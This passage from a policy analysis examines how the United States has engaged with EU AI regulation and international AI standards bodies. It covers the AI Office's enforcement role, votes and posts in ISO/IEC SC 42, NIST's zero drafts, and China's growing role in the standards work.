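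The worry is reasonable, because a duty of confidentiality does not stop hackers from stealing documents. It grew more pressing in 2026, as models became good enough at hacking for their details to matter to national security. That September, the White House briefly tried to keep new American models even from UK AISI, which could only request access. The AI Office can now demand access, so American officials have more reason to worry than they did when the mission wrote its letter.

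### The AI Office's two roles

The AI Office works with CAISI as an equal in the network, but under the AI Act it also supervises the American companies with which CAISI has testing agreements. A method that the ten members agree on could therefore help the office enforce European law.

The network's July 2026 guide gives the AI Office and companies a common reference for disputes over test methods, which they lacked until recently. For example, the office might doubt a company's claim that its model is poor at hacking, obtain access, test the model and get a much higher score. If the company replied that the office had set up the test badly, the office could now cite the guide. All ten network members, including the United States, developed the guide, and it relies heavily on a draft by the US agency NIST, so it would be awkward for an American company to dismiss its methods.

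The company could also cite the guide if the office's testers had tuned the test on the same questions they used for the final score, which the guide advises against. Shared methods benefit careful regulators and protect companies from careless ones, so CAISI has a reason to help write them even if it dislikes the law they might be used to enforce. They would also spare companies from running different tests for each government, a goal of the Biden administration.

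For now, the guide would be of limited use to the AI Office because it does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents, or how to interpret results. The office would need all three to decide whether a company had reduced a systemic risk enough. The members plan to write guidance on agents next, which could be more useful.

No American official is known to have publicly complained about this double role. Lutnick did not mention it when he told CAISI to resist foreign regulation, and neither did Kratsios in New Delhi or NIST when it explained why CAISI takes part in the network. It is also absent from the reported contents of the April 2025 letter. Officials may have discussed it privately, or may not have thought the network's work important enough to affect enforcement.

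European officials have come closer to linking enforcement with international cooperation. In remarks in the autumn of 2026, Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies. She did not say that the cooperation would serve enforcement, but an American official who suspected this could quote the two statements together.

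### Did the protest change the code?

The Commission was due to have the code ready by 2 May 2025 but published it ten weeks late. The American letter arrived shortly before the deadline and may have contributed to the delay. But the experts were also dealing with objections from Meta, Google, publishers and campaigners, any of which could have delayed them.

Signs that the rules were being softened appeared before the letter. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act were worried that the Commission might weaken the rules. They blamed lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. The letter cannot have caused changes that came before it, but the administration's general hostility to European regulation might have.

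The main American requests failed. The Commission adopted a code that still has all three chapters, including the one on safety. The duties for developers, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, began on time in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on the planned date a year later. If the mission did ask the EU to suspend the whole Act, it got only a delay to the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards and inspection bodies that companies would need were not ready, and because it was trying to simplify EU rules for its own economic reasons. American pressure may have strengthened the case for delay.

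A better answer would require the text of the letter, to compare its detailed objections with the draft and the final code. If the experts removed several of the provisions the mission criticised, that would suggest more influence than the dates do. Even then, the government's influence would be hard to separate from that of companies that wanted the same changes.

The United States may have more influence over enforcement than it had over the drafting, because the Commission can choose which companies to investigate and whether to fine them. According to Soares, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its enforcement powers "with confidence and resolve" even before they took effect, because they wanted their view on record before its first decisions. By late November the Commission had shown that it would question American companies, and campaigners were still urging it to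 follow its questions with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines. Imposing a large fine on one of these companies would be harder, since Trump has already threatened trade retaliation over fines under a different law.

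## US work in international standards bodies

A technical standard may eventually replace the EU code of practice, which the US mission protested against in 2025. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. Europe takes many of its standards from international committees. The United States has a vote on the international committee for AI and currently supplies its secretariat and chair.

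### How countries agree on an AI standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up the committee, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards organisations, not governments. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports 49 voting members and 26 observers. Each voting member has one vote, so the United States has the same voting power as Luxembourg.

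A standard normally goes through five stages:

1. A member or working group proposes a project, with an outline and usually a named editor. Members have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. Experts from the interested countries write a working draft.
3. The national organisations comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it until most objections are settled.
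4. The members vote on a "draft international standard". Two-thirds of the voting members must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

Developing international standards is slow. SC 42 allowed 36 months for a standard on AI that nudges people towards particular choices, with the main vote scheduled for June 2026 and publication for April 2027.

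If all 49 members vote on a draft and no one else does, it needs 33 votes in favour, and 13 votes against will defeat it. The United States cannot pass or block a draft alone. The 27 EU countries vote separately. They could not pass a draft alone even if all of them were members, but 13 of them could block one.

### What the American posts are worth

The United States still holds both top posts in SC 42. ISO lists ANSI, the private body that represents the country in ISO, as the secretariat, and Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since it began. ANSI also runs the secretariat of the parent committee, JTC 1, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology*.

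These posts bring early knowledge of upcoming work and some control over the calendar, but no extra votes, and ISO expects a chair to set aside national interests. Much of the influence over content belongs to lower-level officials, the convenors who run the working groups and the editors who handle the text. Ireland runs two of the five main groups (basic concepts and trustworthiness), and the United States (data), Japan (uses) and China (computing methods) run one each.

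The private sector leads INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, and NIST is only one participant. The administration therefore does not control the American vote, although Commerce Secretary Lutnick can tell CAISI to seek "dominance" of standards.

### From a standard to European law

The European route runs through CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are also national standards bodies. The first standard to complete it for the AI Act was EN 18286, on the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems:

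1. The European Commission asked for standards in May 2023 and amended its request in January 2025.
2. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote a draft.
3. The national bodies had 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, to vote and send comments. Seventeen partner organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, could comment too, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.
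4. The standard had been published by the end of July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced.
5. The Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The fifth step, publication in the Official Journal, gives EN 18286 its legal force; without it, the standard would be only advisory. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, only standards published there carry the presumption of compliance.

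At the second step, JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC text, with or without changes, instead of writing its own. Under the long-standing Vienna and Frankfurt agreements, ISO and IEC can also develop a text together with CEN and CENELEC and vote on it in parallel. How far these agreements apply to AI is not settled. SC 42 listed the question as a challenge in 2024, and a year later reported cooperation on many projects and continuing talks. For example, SC 42, an IEC committee and JTC 21 planned a joint ballot on a series of specifications for AI in safety-critical equipment.

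The United States has a practical reason to care about SC 42, because Americans help write its standards and Europe can adopt them. ANSI has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, though American companies with European offices can join national committees there. When Europe writes its own standard, as it did with EN 18286, American companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe may have to work with a standard on which their country had no vote. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already existed, but it was not written to show compliance with the AI Act. Smith, who also convenes one of SC 42's joint groups, explains that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole Act.

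In late November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST's main contribution since 2025 is a pilot project to draft standards before the standards bodies start on them. NIST announced it in March 2025, three months before Lutnick gave CAISI its mandate. Under the project, NIST prepares a detailed text called a "zero draft" with public comment, then offers it to a standards body as a proposal. According to NIST, people kept asking for both faster AI standards and a wider range of experts to write them, which are hard to combine.

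NIST proposed four topics for the pilot and chose two, the testing of AI and the public documentation of AI models and datasets. One of the two it left out was technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, a main subject of the network's first meeting. NIST said it based its choice on stakeholders' views and tried to avoid overlap with existing projects. It may return to the topic.

The documentation draft is further along. NIST published an outline for comment, *Extended Outline* (NIST, 2025), in September 2025 and a full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), in July 2026. The full draft contains templates for describing a model or dataset and advice on what to publish. For example, test results help a buyer decide whether a model is suitable, but they may also help an attacker. The draft is already written in ISO's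 style, in which "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard. NIST stresses that the draft creates no legal duty.

The EU code of practice also has a form for documenting models, but it is mainly for regulators and companies that build on a model, while NIST's templates are for the public. Even so, an international standard based on NIST's draft would give American companies an alternative to cite when they think a European request is excessive.

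NIST will revise the draft and give it to INCITS/AI, which must decide whether to propose it to SC 42. SC 42's members must then vote to accept it. If they do, Amironesei and Dunietz write, NIST expects to contribute heavily but will be "just one voice among many". Dunietz was similarly cautious in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, telling an audience that NIST was excited to see "whether" the process would work.

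NIST's testing draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026. NIST plans a general framework for testing rather than particular methods. SC 42 is already developing a series on AI testing through a joint group with two British convenors, so NIST's text will have to accommodate that work.

The zero drafts are the best evidence that the United States is acting in this field, not only talking about it, because there are texts to read. Neither draft had reached SC 42 by then, so they are not yet evidence of influence abroad.

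### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI announced its own project on AI agents on 17 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. The project responds to a concern that people will not use agents that they cannot trust or that cannot work with one another's software. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards and "U.S. leadership in international standards bodies", open protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

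A standard for AI agents might, for example, settle how an agent proves its identity. If an agent tries to pay an invoice, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person allowed the payment. With a common way to prove both, an agent from one company could deal with a bank that uses another company's software.

NIST used slightly milder language than Lutnick, writing of cementing dominance "at the technological frontier" but of leadership in standards bodies.

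The plans for those bodies so far lack detail. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the agency will work with other parts of government, including the National Science Foundation, to involve more people and "maintain leadership on AI agents". It gives no committee, proposal or date for the international work. The parts with dates were domestic: a request for information on agent security, a paper on identity and listening sessions with particular industries.

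The second line of work may matter more, since software companies often adopt a protocol because others use it, without waiting for an international standards body to vote. If agents around the world run on American protocols, SC 42 may end up approving the protocols that companies have already adopted.

### Has the United States opposed European codes there?

There is no evidence that the United States has opposed the EU code of practice in SC 42. The code never came before the committee, so no one could vote on it. American delegates could oppose it only indirectly, by resisting a standard modelled on it or by promoting a rival.

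The most detailed public record of American objections predates Trump's return to office. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists the 34 resolutions that SC 42 passed in Versailles in October 2024 and notes who objected. The United States objected to four, all of which requested a ballot on a new project.

| Proposed project | Proposed editor from | Others who objected |
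|---|---|---|
| A framework for describing machine learning models | China | Britain |
| Removing identifying details from training data | India | None |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, Britain |
| Quality of the data that generative AI produces | India | Australia, Britain, Germany |

None of them is a European text, and Britain objected six times, more often than the United States did. The record does not include reasons for the objections. The first US objection is weak evidence of hostility to China, since the other three concerned Indian editors and the United States did not object to the reappointment of two Chinese editors.

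The United States also did not object to two proposals that a government wary of regulation might be expected to oppose. One, which the committee approved unanimously, was to set up a joint group, with a Swiss co-convenor, on schemes for checking whether AI systems meet requirements. The other was a template for documenting the ethical implications of AI, to which Germany and Britain objected.

All four disputed requests went ahead despite the American objections. By September 2025, SC 42's programme included new work on model description and on the quality of generative AI output, which appear to be the first and last projects in the table.

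There is no known public record of how the United States has voted in SC 42 since January 2025. The United States has not withdrawn, and it is listed among the countries at the parent committee's meetings in Chengdu, China, in November 2025 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) and São Paulo in May 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Attendance does not show what the delegates argued for, and a published vote would mainly show what INCITS/AI had agreed on. Leaked comments on a draft or an account from a European delegate would be better evidence of a campaign against European ideas, but neither has come to light.

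### The G7, the OECD and the ITU

These forums differ in that their members are governments, so an American position there would be the administration's own. The evidence is no better, though. The Action Plan criticizes all three and calls for promoting the American approach there, but these are only statements of intent. No American vote, written comment or amendment against a European code is publicly known in any of the three since Trump returned to office.

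The existing texts are also hard to describe as European, because the United States accepted them. It agreed to the G7 code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, under Biden, and it supported the OECD's AI principles when the OECD adopted them in 2019, during Trump's first term.

The clearest recorded vote came in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to AP (2026). The vote shows that the administration is willing to vote almost alone against an international AI body. But the panel will study AI, not write standards or codes, and the proposal did not come from Europe.

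ISO lists the ITU, the OECD and the European Commission as SC 42 liaison organisations, which can follow the work and contribute but not vote. One project in SC 42's programme began as an OECD proposal. An idea that the United States rejects in another forum can therefore come back in SC 42, where the country has one of 49 votes.

### China's place in SC 42

American policy documents on these bodies name China as the rival, and China is active in SC 42. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, Sun Wei of China's market regulator said that China was leading work on 29 basic AI standards in ISO and IEC and on 49 more for particular industries, according to the Chinese newspaper report *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026). The report describes a move by China from active participation to leadership.

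Those figures come from officials with an interest in a high number. They also cover ISO and IEC as a whole, so they cannot be used to calculate China's share of SC 42's 61 active projects. Leading a project usually means proposing it and supplying the editor, but the other countries still have to approve the text.

Another official, Fan Kefeng, said that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data quality standard that China had led, as an important technical reference for checking compliance with AI rules. The claim is Fan's alone, and a reference is much weaker than a harmonised standard. If he is right, though, China has begun to use the same route into Europe that makes SC 42 valuable to the United States.

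The data quality series also shows that the language of rivalry describes the daily work poorly. The data group responsible for the series has an American convenor, David Boyd, and the parts have had editors from Japan, South Korea and the United States as well as a Chinese lead.

### Can anyone dominate a consensus body?

The argument against Lutnick's aim is that it defeats itself. A standard is useful because many countries accept it, and they accept it partly because they helped to make it. If delegates see a draft as a tool of American policy, they have a reason to vote against it regardless of its quality, and 13 votes against are enough to defeat it. The US would also gain little from winning arguments in SC 42 if Europe and Asia then used other standards. The EU has shown that it will write its own, and five of the network's members signed a pact in June 2026 to gain more say in global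 AI rules.

The reply is that "dominance" is a boastful word for being useful, because good drafts win votes whoever writes them. Most delegations have few experts and little time, and would rather correct a sound text than start from nothing. The country that writes the first draft chooses the definitions and structure, which later changes tend to leave alone. Something like this happened in the network, whose July 2026 guide took much of its structure from NIST AI 800-2 although Britain was coordinating the work.

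The reply defends NIST's work better than it defends Lutnick's statement. NIST's method works only if other countries believe it will accept changes, which is presumably why it keeps repeating that it will be one voice among many. Lutnick's statement gives them reason to doubt that, and it wins no votes. It probably does little damage among engineers who have worked together for years, but national standards bodies also listen to their governments, some of which have faced American tariff threats.

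The documentation draft should be the first real test. If INCITS/AI proposes it, SC 42 will consider an American text on a subject close to that of its model description project, which has a Chinese editor and which SC 42 took up over American objections. NIST may have to persuade the members that they need both, or agree to merge its work into the other project.
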